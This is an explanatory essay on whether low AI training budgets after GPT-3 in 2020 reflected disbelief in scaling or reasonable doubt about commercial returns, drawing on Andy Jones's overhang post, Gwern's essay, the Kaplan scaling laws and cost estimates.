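# Did low AI training budgets in 2020 reflect disbelief in scaling or rational doubt about returns?

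## What was the dispute over AI budgets in 2020?

In May 2020 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a text-generating model. Outside estimates put the computing for its training at about $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development. Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) brought this comparison to wide attention in July, and people who write about the risks of advanced AI began to argue over the gap. Some concluded that the large firms were underinvesting because their leaders did not believe that bigger models would keep improving. Others thought the budgets were sensible because nobody knew whether a bigger model would earn back its cost. Whether the 2020 budgets were a mistake depends on what the firms knew and why they held back, even though annual spending on AI computing has since reached hundreds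 of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

### GPT-3 and its cost

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns in a training run, a single large computation. A computer feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), compares its guess at the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Most of the cost comes from the chips and the time they run. Researchers call the amount of calculation "compute" and often measure it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

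Two years before GPT-3, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) singled out the compute used to train one model, rather than the size of a company's data centres, as the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. By that measure, the largest runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Willingness to pay was therefore already helping to set the pace of AI well before anyone argued about whether firms were willing to spend enough.

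GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, its predecessor of 2019. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report that they trained it on 300 billion tokens. Each parameter costs about six operations per token: a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its guess, and twice that again when the computer works out the corrections. That gives

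6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations,

or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. As Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) points out, this was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from DeepMind, the London laboratory that belongs to Google's parent company. Runs of roughly this size were within reach of more than one organisation.

The dollar figure comes from Li's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, written for Lambda, a company that sells cloud computing. Li assumed a common Nvidia chip working at 28 trillion operations a second. Training GPT-3 on one chip would take 355 years and, at $1.50 an hour, cost $4.6 million. The true cost could be lower, because the chip also has faster circuits that Li mostly left out, or higher, because chips rarely reach their theoretical speed. The estimate covers one training run and excludes salaries,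 which Jones guessed added another $10 million. A software bug had let some test questions into the training data, but Brown and colleagues write that training was too expensive for OpenAI to repeat.

The money paid for GPT-3, a model that could take on a new task from a handful of examples in its input. Earlier systems usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each task. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, against 68.0% for the best earlier system. It did poorly on tests of judging whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues warned that models of this size were expensive and inconvenient to run. They reported benchmark scores at length but did not discuss whether anyone would pay for the product.

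### What the scaling laws had measured

OpenAI had reason to expect that a model of this size would work. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described experiments on models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, with datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They recorded each model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Loss fell along smooth curves as the models grew, as the data grew and as the compute grew:

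- for parameters N, L = (N₀/N)^0.076
- for tokens of data D, L = (D₀/D)^0.095
- for compute C, divided in the best way between model size and data, L = (C₀/C)^0.050

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants fitted to the experiments, and each formula holds only while nothing else limits performance. Because the exponents are small, the loss falls steadily, but each further reduction takes a large increase in scale. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute, if the trend continued that far. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually.

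Both sides of the later argument found support in these regularities, which researchers call scaling laws. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the result as both a basis for predicting the performance of large models from small ones and a formal statement of diminishing returns. An investor also needs to know whether lower loss makes a model more useful, and whether greater usefulness brings in revenue. Kaplan and colleagues left the first question open. They suggested that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt gains in ability, and called for research on whether lower loss improves performance on tasks people care about.

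The laws also suggested that the best way to use ten times the compute was to make the model about five times larger and roughly double the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3. Brown and colleagues then tested the laws with GPT-3 by training eight models of increasing size, and found that the compute curve continued for another factor of a hundred with little or no deviation. So by the middle of 2020, anyone who read the two papers could see that the loss was predictable over an enormous range, but there was much less evidence about profits.

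### From unused hardware to unspent money

Jones called the situation an "overhang", a term AI forecasters were already using for computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody develops the software. *Computing Overhang*, on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, emphasizes new algorithms that suddenly make far better use of existing computers.

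Jones extended the term "overhang" to budgets, arguing that firms knew the method and could buy the chips, but had not decided to pay for them. An overhang could then be unspent money as well as unused hardware.

*Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) argues that the phrase has no agreed meaning and proposes one close to Jones's, that the largest training runs could quickly become much larger. The useful concept for the argument about 2020 is a spending overhang, which is the gap between the models that people could build with available money and hardware and the models that anyone has paid for.

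### Three explanations of the gap

The comments under Jones's post contain, in rough form, the three explanations that people have given ever since.

Under the disbelief explanation, budgets were low because decision makers thought that larger models would not be much more capable. On this account, they rejected the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks become generally capable when made large enough. A weaker form of the hypothesis is that researchers must first find new algorithms and can then scale those up. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and the best-known advocate of the disbelief explanation, thought that Google's laboratories did not believe the hypothesis the way OpenAI's leaders did.

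According to the rational-doubt explanation, budgets were low because expected profits, on the evidence of the time, did not justify more. One commenter under *Are we in an AI overhang?* wondered how many people at Google could sign a $15 million cheque, noted that at least one of them would have to believe in a large market for GPT-3, and doubted that the market was big enough to be worth Google's time. A person can doubt the size of the market while fully accepting the scaling laws.

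A further explanation is that inertia kept firms from acting on what some of their own staff believed. Another commenter compared the laboratories with established carmakers, which switched slowly to electric cars even though any executive could have thought for fifteen years that they were the future.

Much of the dispute between the first two camps comes from confusing what firms could have built with why they did not build it. Jones's definition invites this confusion by describing an overhang as an ability to build that has gone unused "because no-one's realised it's possible", which makes the cause part of the definition. The term is more useful if it covers only the unused ability, with rational doubt as one possible explanation for it. An oil company may leave a known field untouched because the price of oil is too low, but the oil is still there. Showing that the doubt was reasonable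 therefore does not show that there was no overhang, and the success of later, larger models does not by itself show that the doubt was foolish.

Disbelief can be reasonable too. Gwern admits to expecting the scaling curves to bend before models reached 100 billion parameters, and to being surprised when they did not. Even after seeing GPT-3's results, Brown and colleagues thought that scaling up pure text prediction would probably run into limits. An executive with less evidence a year earlier could reasonably have been sceptical too.

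Disbelief and rational doubt can overlap. Let p be the chance that a much larger model turns out much more capable, V the profit the firm would keep if it did, and K the cost of the run. Ignoring smaller gains, the run is worth paying for, on average, when p × V is greater than K. Disbelief means thinking p is low. Rational doubt is a justified judgement that p × V is less than K, and it may rest on a low p, a low V (for example, because customers are few or rivals can copy the product), or both. A firm with good reasons for thinking p is low fits both descriptions. Inertia differs from both because people inside the firm think p × V exceeds K, perhaps correctly, but the firm still does not fund the run.

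### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can read off an executive's private estimate of p, but the explanations imply different behaviour.

If disbelief kept the budgets down, there should be few cheap tests of scaling, because a test looks pointless to someone already sure of the answer. A disbelieving firm should also change course once a rival shows results, even if the rival has no revenue.

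A firm that rationally doubts the returns should behave more like a cautious investor, running small tests and then somewhat larger ones, because a cheap test can show whether an expensive run is worth the risk. Its spending should then follow expected revenue, rising as customers or products become more likely. OpenAI's path looks partly like this, since Kaplan and colleagues worked with small models before the company paid for a large one. We can therefore infer little from staged testing alone about how strongly a firm believes in scaling.

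If inertia kept budgets low, there should be insiders who saw the opportunity, asked for compute and were refused. There should also have been delays even after leaders accepted the evidence.

These signs are harder to tell apart in practice. A striking result will sway people who doubted the returns as well as people who disbelieved in scaling, because a more capable model is also easier to sell. It is more informative if a firm raised its spending sharply before it had any prospect of customers, which suggests that it had disbelieved in scaling and changed its mind, or if it accepted the result but waited for a market, which suggests that it doubted the returns. Refusals are also ambiguous, since a manager may turn down a request because the idea seems wrong or because the business case is weak, and neither reason is inertia. A missing test is not always evidence either, because firms do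 not publish everything they try. One of the first questions under Jones's post was whether Google had already trained such models in private.

### Why people worried about AI risk cared

The people who took up Jones's argument worried about how suddenly AI could advance, rather than about missed returns. Chips get cheaper gradually, so capability should also rise gradually as long as hardware sets the limit. But a budget can rise a hundredfold as soon as someone with the authority approves it. On the trend OpenAI had measured, that increase would deliver about two years of growth at once, leaving researchers little chance to study the systems in between.

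The low cost of running a trained model added to the worry. In the discussion under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, one commenter observed that training a neural network costs millions of times more than running it. Anyone who could afford to train a dangerously capable model could therefore run thousands of copies immediately. Another commenter found the high cost of training reassuring, because such a model could not quickly retrain itself. Someone replied that GPT-3 picks up new tasks from examples, without retraining.

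Some people concluded that AI should advance as fast as possible, so that the best systems always used most of the available hardware and no backlog could build up. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025) rejects this as suicidal, arguing that researchers are too far from knowing how to make powerful AI safe.

In 2020, Jones feared and expected projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months. Nine months later, Jones conceded that events had fallen well short of those fears. Jones still thought far larger budgets were possible, but had found that persuading the people who controlled them was much harder than expected, and was "not unhappy about this".

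## Why did Andy Jones and Gwern think firms were underinvesting?

Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, and the essayist Gwern both thought large technology companies could easily afford a model far bigger than GPT-3. Jones based his argument mainly on budgets and expected the companies to act within months, while Gwern pointed to what researchers believed and expected most to carry on as before.

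### A billion dollars out of a hundred billion

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones compared GPT-3's cost, about $15 million with salaries, with the budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Each company spent $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital goods such as buildings and machines. Jones rounded their combined spending to $100 billion a year. Training a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute might cost $1 billion or more, about 1% of that total, and Jones thought such a project was "entirely plausible right now".

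The $1 billion figure is higher than Jones's compute prices imply. Jones based those prices on Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000 and performed about 30 trillion operations a second, so 33 of them provide about one petaflop/s. If the buyer writes the chips off over a year, a petaflop/s-day costs roughly $1,000. At that price, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days would cost $3.6 million, somewhat below the $4.6 million that Li estimated for renting the same chips, and a run a hundred times larger would cost about $364 million.

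Jones also estimated a lower bound on the cost. Gaming cards at $1,000 each, running at full speed on their fastest circuits, would bring the price down to about $25 per petaflop/s-day, and the hundredfold run would cost $9 million. Jones doubted that anyone could reach that efficiency but thought a tenfold saving was possible.

Jones thought companies had reason to spend the money because GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value. Executives, Jones argued, only had to stop treating language processing as blue-sky research and start estimating how many quarters it would take to make a profit. As a comparable bet, Jones cited Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, which was raising money in rounds of $2 billion for a technology that Jones considered much further from market. Jones therefore expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times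 larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. One commenter under the post thought rivalry would add to the pressure, since any technology executive could be expected to ask why a competitor had a capability that their own company lacked.

Jones also considered obstacles to a larger run besides money, and dismissed most of them. A model a thousand times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, but the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. Running it might cost $2 a page, which is still cheap compared with a human writer. Jones was less sure about the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their trend to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Jones guessed that this limit came from the short passages of text in their experiments, but said this might be a misunderstanding.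 Another risk was that competitors would copy the model, since nothing like a drug patent protects it. If many companies built one, competition could drive their profits towards zero, but Jones thought there was enough human work to replace that many of them could still make money.

The supply of chips was a problem for the forecast. By Jones's estimate, the chips behind GPT-3 amounted to about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. One run a hundred times larger would therefore take a whole quarter's sales, and Jones accepted that several companies trying at once could exhaust the supply, which Nvidia could not easily increase within months. Connecting 500,000 chips instead of 500 might also require new algorithms, which could also take more than a few months to test. On Jones's own figures, even companies that wanted to build such models would probably have missed the date,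 so their failure to do so by early 2021 is weak evidence of what they believed.

### Conviction as the missing ingredient

Gwern also thought firms could afford larger models, and put the cost lower than Jones did. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of chips and budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Even a hundredfold increase over GPT-3 would cost at most about a hundredth of the Manhattan Project. Google's laboratories had the hardware, the budgets and the people. Gwern concluded that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human", because OpenAI's rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions", which money could not buy.

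In Gwern's account, OpenAI was betting that the scaling hypothesis was true and important, though most of the field rejected it. If OpenAI was right, each success would attract the money for a larger model. Gwern explains OpenAI's change from a pure nonprofit to one that owns a for-profit company in the same way, since it had no rich parent company and needed investors to pay for compute. Gwern also quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who recalled that the ideas for deep learning already existed but researchers had lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

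Gwern thought that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, was too focused on near-term products to bet on scaling, and that DeepMind believed it would have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one.

But Gwern's description of OpenAI also contains a reason for the difference that does not depend on belief. OpenAI had far less money and far fewer staff than DeepMind, and Gwern notes that it could never have won by using DeepMind's methods. Even if both laboratories thought scaling had the same chance of success, OpenAI would have had more reason to gamble on it, because it expected to lose otherwise. DeepMind had Google's income behind it and could wait to see whether scaling worked.

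### The evidence that others did not believe

Gwern's most direct evidence was what researchers said in public. Critics had dismissed one OpenAI result after another, from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-3, and machine learning researchers on Twitter were scornful of scaling. Gwern thought they had a personal stake in rejecting it, since it was easier to tweet that GPT-3 proved scaling was a dead end than to admit that years of intricate work had led nowhere and then ask for tens of millions of dollars of compute.

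This is fair evidence about researchers but weaker evidence about executives, who also have other reasons for their budget decisions and seldom discuss them on Twitter. The evidence about executives is stronger if they got their view of the technology from the same researchers, which seems likely, but Gwern does not show this.

Gwern also cites a 1998 prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that supercomputers powerful enough for human-like AI would exist long before AI researchers were allowed to use them. Moravec expected their owners to reserve them for work such as physics simulations, so AI would have to wait until that much computing power became cheap. Gwern thinks this is what happened. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually treated as the start of the deep learning boom, on two gaming cards with a list price of $500 each, although companies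 and governments had owned much more powerful machines for years. Gwern calls it a blind spot to assume that people will use a resource merely because it exists.

The history shows that a spending overhang can last a long time, but it is less clear that it supports the disbelief explanation. In Moravec's account, AI researchers could not get time on the big machines because the people who controlled them had other priorities. That could have happened even if many AI researchers had believed in neural networks, so it fits the inertia explanation at least as well.

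Gwern's most concrete evidence was the lack of rivals to GPT-3. By 26 October 2020, five months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, Gwern knew of no other model that came near it. None had even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had announced before GPT-3 and which was a tenth of GPT-3's size. Gwern reasoned that if other laboratories had accepted what GPT-3 showed, at least one of them should have been catching up.

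The count includes only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Google had recently trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters, but it was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks. Such networks cost much less to train per parameter, and Gwern compared them to a few hundred shallow models glued together. Excluding Google's model makes sense for measuring who was willing to pay for compute. But people at Google evidently thought that larger models were better and were looking for a cheaper way to build them, so the exclusion hides some evidence of belief in scaling.

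### What the argument leaves out

Jones's comparison shows that the companies could have afforded a much larger run, but not that it would have been a good investment. A project's share of the budget doesn't indicate its chance of success or the profit it would bring, and by the same test a company with $20 billion to spend on research could justify almost any project. The comparison also uses the combined spending of three companies, although one company would have had to pay. For Google alone, $1 billion was about 5% of a year's research budget and more than sixty times what Jones thought GPT-3 had cost in total.

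Waymo is a better argument, because it shows that investors would put billions into AI long before it earned anything. But people already spent enormous sums on transport, so an investor could estimate what a driverless taxi would be worth. It was much harder to estimate what anyone would pay for a program that continues a piece of text.

Jones's post offers little evidence of GPT-3's economic value. When a commenter asked for some, someone suggested a collection of user experiments and OpenAI's website. Another reader found the experiments mostly entertaining rather than commercial, though a few of OpenAI's examples looked more promising. The best answer in the thread was that Google could use GPT-3 to summarise web pages and adverts for its search engine, where even a modest improvement should be worth billions at Google's scale. Somebody else pointed out that Google Search already used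 a smaller language model, so the larger one would have had to earn back its cost through the improvement alone.

There is also some tension in Jones's reasoning. Jones doubted that compute could cost as little as $25 a petaflop/s-day, because somebody would otherwise have built GPT-3 much sooner. That assumes people soon take advantage of cheap opportunities. A sceptic could use the same assumption to argue that if the $1 billion run were such a good investment, somebody would already be making it. Jones may have been right to trust the market about the price of compute and distrust it about the value of large models, but the post does not explain why the two cases differ. When someone suggested in the comments that Google might have good reason to hold back, the reply was that even a 70% chance of a world-changing product would justify a billion dollars. But the companies may have doubted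 that the odds were that high.

Gwern's count has a different weakness, since companies do not announce everything they are working on. Five months is also a short time to notice a rival's result, get a budget approved, gather data and train a very large model. Google had needed about half a year to build a model eight times larger than GPT-2, according to one of Jones's commenters, and GPT-3 was a much bigger step.

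Companies can publish their models long after they start work on them. DeepMind published its large language model Gopher only in December 2021, in *Scaling Language Models*. Gwern later judged, from when work on Gopher had apparently begun, that DeepMind had turned towards scaling fairly soon after GPT-3. Outsiders could not see this in October 2020. The count of published models was correct, but it did not distinguish companies that had rejected scaling from those that had just started.

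In August 2020 another LessWrong commenter argued that companies would build larger models even if they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis, because larger models plainly worked better. In the commenter's view, OpenAI's conviction let it make one big jump, but its rivals would get there one paper at a time, at most a handful of years later. Gwern replied that a handful of years decides who gets there first, and that countless companies could have gained the same kind of advantage before AlexNet and did not. Both thought OpenAI was unusual in treating size as the main explanation of intelligence, but the commenter expected ordinary competition to close the gap.

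### Jones expected a race and Gwern did not

Jones and Gwern made nearly opposite forecasts, though people often cite them together. Jones assumed that a striking demonstration would change minds quickly, so he expected GPT-3 to set off a rush to build much larger models. Gwern doubted that many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. He thought that resistance to scaling was too entrenched, and that rivals would not admit their mistake until it was too late to overtake OpenAI.

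Companies were slow to respond to GPT-3 over the next year, which fit Gwern's view. But this only modestly supports the disbelief explanation, since companies that accepted GPT-3's results but saw no market for them would have been just as slow.

Jones's picture looks better in the longer run. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in an editor's note from October 2025, answers "Roughly, yes" to the question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race. But the race began later than Jones expected, and the trigger was OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, rather than GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern had predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. A later note describes this as the essay's most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT's sudden popularity panicked those companies into dropping their caution.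 Gwern adds that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page would be.

This history complicates Gwern's original explanation. The companies learned little from ChatGPT about whether larger models were more capable, but they did learn that a great many people wanted to use one. If that was what finally made them hurry, uncertainty about customers had probably been holding them back, along with the fear of embarrassment. By Gwern's own account, Google Brain and DeepMind were already prioritizing scaling by May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. They seem to have changed their minds about the technology first and about its commercial urgency later.

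### What they thought a year later

About nine months after the original post, a commenter pointed out that nobody had announced a project with close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Google had published a model with many times more parameters, but it was another mixture of experts. Jones agreed that the post now read as "shrill". Jones still thought there was a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely.

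The forecast had depended on executives seeing in GPT-3 what Jones saw, and Jones traced part of the error to mistaking an extreme reaction for a fairly typical one. GPT-3 had changed Jones's view of AI enormously. Jones knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even in circles where people already worried about the subject.

Jones still believed in the overhang but had found it hard to persuade the people who controlled the money. That difficulty is consistent with all three explanations.

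Gwern was more definite, saying in a 2021 LessWrong comment that nobody had built a model much bigger than GPT-3 because nobody at the companies that mattered "truly believes in scaling or wishes to commit the necessary resources". GPT-3 had reached the limit of what an ordinary industrial research budget could buy. The next big step would cost much more, though still only a small fraction of what governments and drug companies spend on projects that fail.

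The "or" in that sentence joins two different explanations. A company may believe in scaling completely and still not want to commit the resources, because it thinks the next model would cost more than it is worth commercially. In the same comment, Gwern complained that OpenAI, too, had been resting on its laurels while turning into a software business. OpenAI was the one company whose belief in scaling Gwern had never questioned, and a year after GPT-3 it had not produced a much larger model either.

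## What reasons were there in 2020 to doubt the returns?

A company could accept that a larger model would predict text better and still see no way to make money from it. One commenter under *Are we in an AI overhang?* wondered who at Google could sign a $15 million cheque, but first noted that Google had no obvious use for GPT-3. Gmail already suggested words as people typed, probably with a much cheaper model, and the commenter thought the extra accuracy might be worth little. Google could perhaps rent GPT-3 to its cloud customers, if enough of them wanted it. The commenter guessed that Google was looking for better network designs, and thought it a little early to focus on enlarging existing ones. Someone replied that if a model 10,000 times larger might come close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, better designs were the wrong priority.

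Another LessWrong user, Ilverin the Stupid and Offensive, asked in *All of Ilverin the Stupid and Offensive's Comments + Replies* whether the extra performance would be worth the extra compute. Running the algorithms of 1997 at enormous scale would have improved their results, but perhaps not enough to make them economically useful, and the same might be true of the algorithms of 2020. Even an obviously valuable product could lose money. If a self-driving car cost $20 billion to train, the company would have to earn that back before its competitors caught up.

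Ilverin asked whether there was more than a 30% chance that Google was right for the next five years or so. Jones replied that the other 70% was worth a billion-dollar bet. This assumes that Google would be missing a trillion-dollar technology if it was wrong. It might be missing only a modest profit, and a 70% chance of that would not obviously justify the bet.

### Five steps from compute to profit

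For money spent on training to come back as profit, five things had to go right:

| Step | Evidence in the summer of 2020 |
|---|---|
| More compute lowers the model's prediction error | Strong, up to the size of GPT-3 |
| Lower error brings useful abilities | Good on many tests, poor on some |
| The abilities make a product that people can rely on | Demonstrations and early experiments |
| Customers pay for the product | Very little, since OpenAI's first commercial product was only weeks old |
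| The company keeps some of the revenue as profit | None |

In the inequality p × V > K, prediction error and abilities determine p, the chance that a much larger model turns out much more capable. Reliability, customers and competition determine V, the profit the company would keep. Someone who gave each of these five steps an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones had succeeded, would give all five only a 33% chance. The investment could still be worthwhile if the profit were large enough, but someone could be fairly confident about every step and still hesitate to invest.

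The scaling laws describe only the fall in prediction error. Kaplan and colleagues compared this fall to economic growth, which can look smooth in total without showing anything about the particular technologies behind it. Similarly, a company could forecast its next model's prediction error without knowing what the model would be able to do.

GPT-3 provided some evidence about abilities. OpenAI's researchers found that scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, rose smoothly with model size. The largest model scored 71.2%, compared with 68.0% for a system that had extra training for such questions and could look things up. But these results covered only models that already existed. One reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked for concrete examples of what a model bigger than GPT-3 would do better, so that people could check them when it arrived. An executive would have needed such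 examples before estimating sales.

### The warning in the scaling laws

For a run as large as Jones proposed, even the fall in prediction error was uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own formulas contradict each other at large scale:

- With compute C divided in the best way, the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.050.
- That division puts most of the compute into a larger model, so the training data D grows slowly, in proportion to about C^0.26.
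- When data is the limit, the loss falls in proportion to D^−0.095. Combined with the slow growth of the data, this gives a fall of only about C^−0.03.

The compute formula therefore predicts that loss will fall faster than the data can support. At some point its predicted loss drops below the lowest the data formula allows, so the formulas must fail at or before that point. This point is the limit of about 10,000 petaflop/s-days that Jones had mentioned. Kaplan and colleagues expected it at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but warned that each number could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

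That puts the limit between 1,000 and 100,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, which was already inside the range, and a run a hundred times larger would use 364,000, well above it. The estimate is extremely sensitive to small changes. Kaplan and colleagues give two slightly different rounded formulas for the growth of the data, and setting the predictions equal gives a crossing near 11,000 petaflop/s-days with one and near 106,000 with the other.

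It was also unclear what would happen beyond the point where the two curves cross. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a model might by then have learned all the reliable information in text, in which case the loss would stop falling. A milder possibility is that their recipe would run short of data. If the loss then followed the slower curve, a hundred times more compute would lower it by about 13% instead of 21%, and a company could lower it further by collecting more data.

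Several commenters on Jones's post discussed the problem. One thought the limit was more likely to be above the estimate than below it, because GPT-3 was still on the curve. GPT-3 was also trained on passages twice as long as those in the original experiments, which gave it more to learn from. Another commenter thought companies could certainly train a much larger model, but would run out of data before compute.

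Better evidence came in October. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained similar networks on images, video and mathematics problems. They described the loss by

L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is model size or compute, x₀ and α are constants fitted to the experiments, and L∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the data is partly unpredictable. For images they could estimate L∞. For language they could not, even using GPT-3's results, so there was no clear sign yet of where the curve would level off.

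Their image experiments also weakened the assumption that useful progress ends when the loss curve flattens. When they trained the image models further to classify pictures, larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped falling. The mathematics results were less encouraging. Larger models solved more problems, but their success on problems harder than those in training depended almost entirely on how well they did on the familiar kind, and size gave them no further advantage.

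According to a commenter under *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes*, different scaling laws apparently resolved the contradiction. But an executive who read the original paper in mid-2020 would have found a warning from the people who discovered the trend that it might end before a billion-dollar run finished.

A weaker objection, from one commenter, was that returns fall off beyond a certain level of investment, because AI research depends on particular breakthroughs and parallel research may not help much. This may be true of research in general, but GPT-3 is a poor example because OpenAI kept almost the same design as GPT-2 and made it much larger.

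### Errors and the cost of checking

GPT-3's uneven abilities made it hard to build a product on. It could add and subtract two-digit numbers, which nobody had set out to teach it, but failed with four-digit ones. Its developers reported that it repeated itself, contradicted itself and became incoherent over long passages. It also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

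GPT-3 was also awkward to instruct. It had learned to continue text, so a user who wanted an answer had to write an opening that the answer would naturally follow, usually with a few worked examples. OpenAI's own researchers thought a useful assistant might need to pursue goals rather than just predict words, and they proposed training models on human judgements. If they were right, the obstacle to a good product was partly the training method, and a company could reasonably work on the method with its existing models before paying for one a hundred times larger.

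Errors also limit how much labour a model can save. USV's *Some Thoughts on GPT-3* (2020), from a venture capital firm, gives customer support as an obvious use, but advises against sending answers that nobody has checked. Suppose a person takes w minutes to write a reply and c minutes to check a draft, and that a share q of the drafts are usable. If the person rewrites the bad ones from scratch, the average time saved per reply is

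q × w − c

If a person takes ten minutes to write a document and two to check the model's draft, and 80% of drafts are usable, the model saves six minutes per document on average. If checking takes eight minutes, because the errors are subtle or the subject is technical, it saves nothing. A larger model produces more usable drafts, but someone still has to check them until the company trusts the model enough to stop. Moderate improvements would therefore bring moderate savings, and the largest savings would come only once the model was reliable enough to work alone.

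OpenAI's researchers made a similar point about propaganda. A social media bot that makes sense 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how many bots an operator can run. They also consulted professional analysts about well-funded hacking groups, some backed by governments. The analysts had seen no change in those groups' operations since GPT-2. They judged that language models might not be worth significant resources, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and methods of controlling what they wrote were immature. Such groups presumably worry less than Google about bad publicity, so their lack of interest suggests there was real doubt about the models' usefulness.

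Self-driving cars were the obvious reason to doubt that returns would come soon. Jones had treated Waymo's funding as an encouraging precedent, but Waymo is also an example of how long a company can wait for a working product. One participant in the discussion noted that self-driving had still not arrived, and had once expected driving to be easier for a computer than writing Harry Potter parodies. Someone replied that driving is very unforgiving of mistakes, whereas people can easily fix bad text. This is a good reason to expect language models to reach the market sooner, but somebody has to read the text to fix it, so the company still has to pay for checking.

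### Early views of GPT-3's usefulness

People with relevant experience were impressed by GPT-3 but unsure what it was worth. *Is GPT3 Useful for NLG* (Reiter, 2020) considered its use in natural language generation, the field of building software that writes text. Reiter thought it might suit search advertisements, product descriptions and political tweets, because people expect these to be memorable and well written but not necessarily accurate. It might also help developers build better writing tools. Reiter would have been "very surprised" if it had transformed the field, but offered no opinion on other uses, such as answering questions.

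Investors were more hopeful but no more certain. In July, Frank Chen and Sonal Chokshi of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz discussed whether a start-up could build a good chatbot or customer support agent on GPT-3. Chen said it was "too early to tell" (Chen and Chokshi 2020, *16 Minutes on the News #37*). He pointed to a gap between what the model had been shown to do and what companies needed. A start-up that wants software to summarise its customers' complaints has little use for a model that can complete analogies. Chen expected that OpenAI would have to talk to dozens of start-ups before the product was as easy to use as an online payment service.

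In Chen's hypothetical example of success, a start-up that raised $10 million might spend half of it on data, specialist staff and rented chips. A future version of GPT-3 might cut that $5 million to $100,000, but the start-up would keep the saving. Even if the model's owner received the whole $100,000, it would need 150 such customers to recover the $15 million that Jones estimated for GPT-3, and 10,000 to recover $1 billion, before running costs. Large companies might pay more, and customers might pay again every year. Still, Chen's hopeful numbers make it much easier to see how GPT-3 could pay for itself than how a model a hundred times more expensive could.

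Jones's readers suggested products such as a model that could tell an estate agent who was about to buy a home, and one that could explain the law to ordinary people through a free search engine. A sceptic asked why anyone should believe that GPT-3 could do the first, remarking, "I can imagine dragons flying around but that doesn't mean that they exist." The sceptic expected its answers about the law to be coherent but often wrong.

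### The cost of running larger models

Running costs were a weaker reason for doubt, at least for products people pay to use. OpenAI's researchers estimated that GPT-3 needed about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages, or a few cents of electricity. Jones guessed that the hardware cost about five times as much as the electricity, which comes to roughly 500 pages per dollar. Jones then multiplied this cost by a thousand to get $2 a page for a run a thousand times larger.

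That was probably too pessimistic. The cost per page depends mainly on model size, and under the scaling laws of the time the best size grows more slowly than compute (C), in proportion to C^0.73. With a hundred times the compute, the model would be about 29 times larger and cost about 6 cents a page. With a thousand times the compute, it would be about 155 times larger and cost about 31 cents a page.

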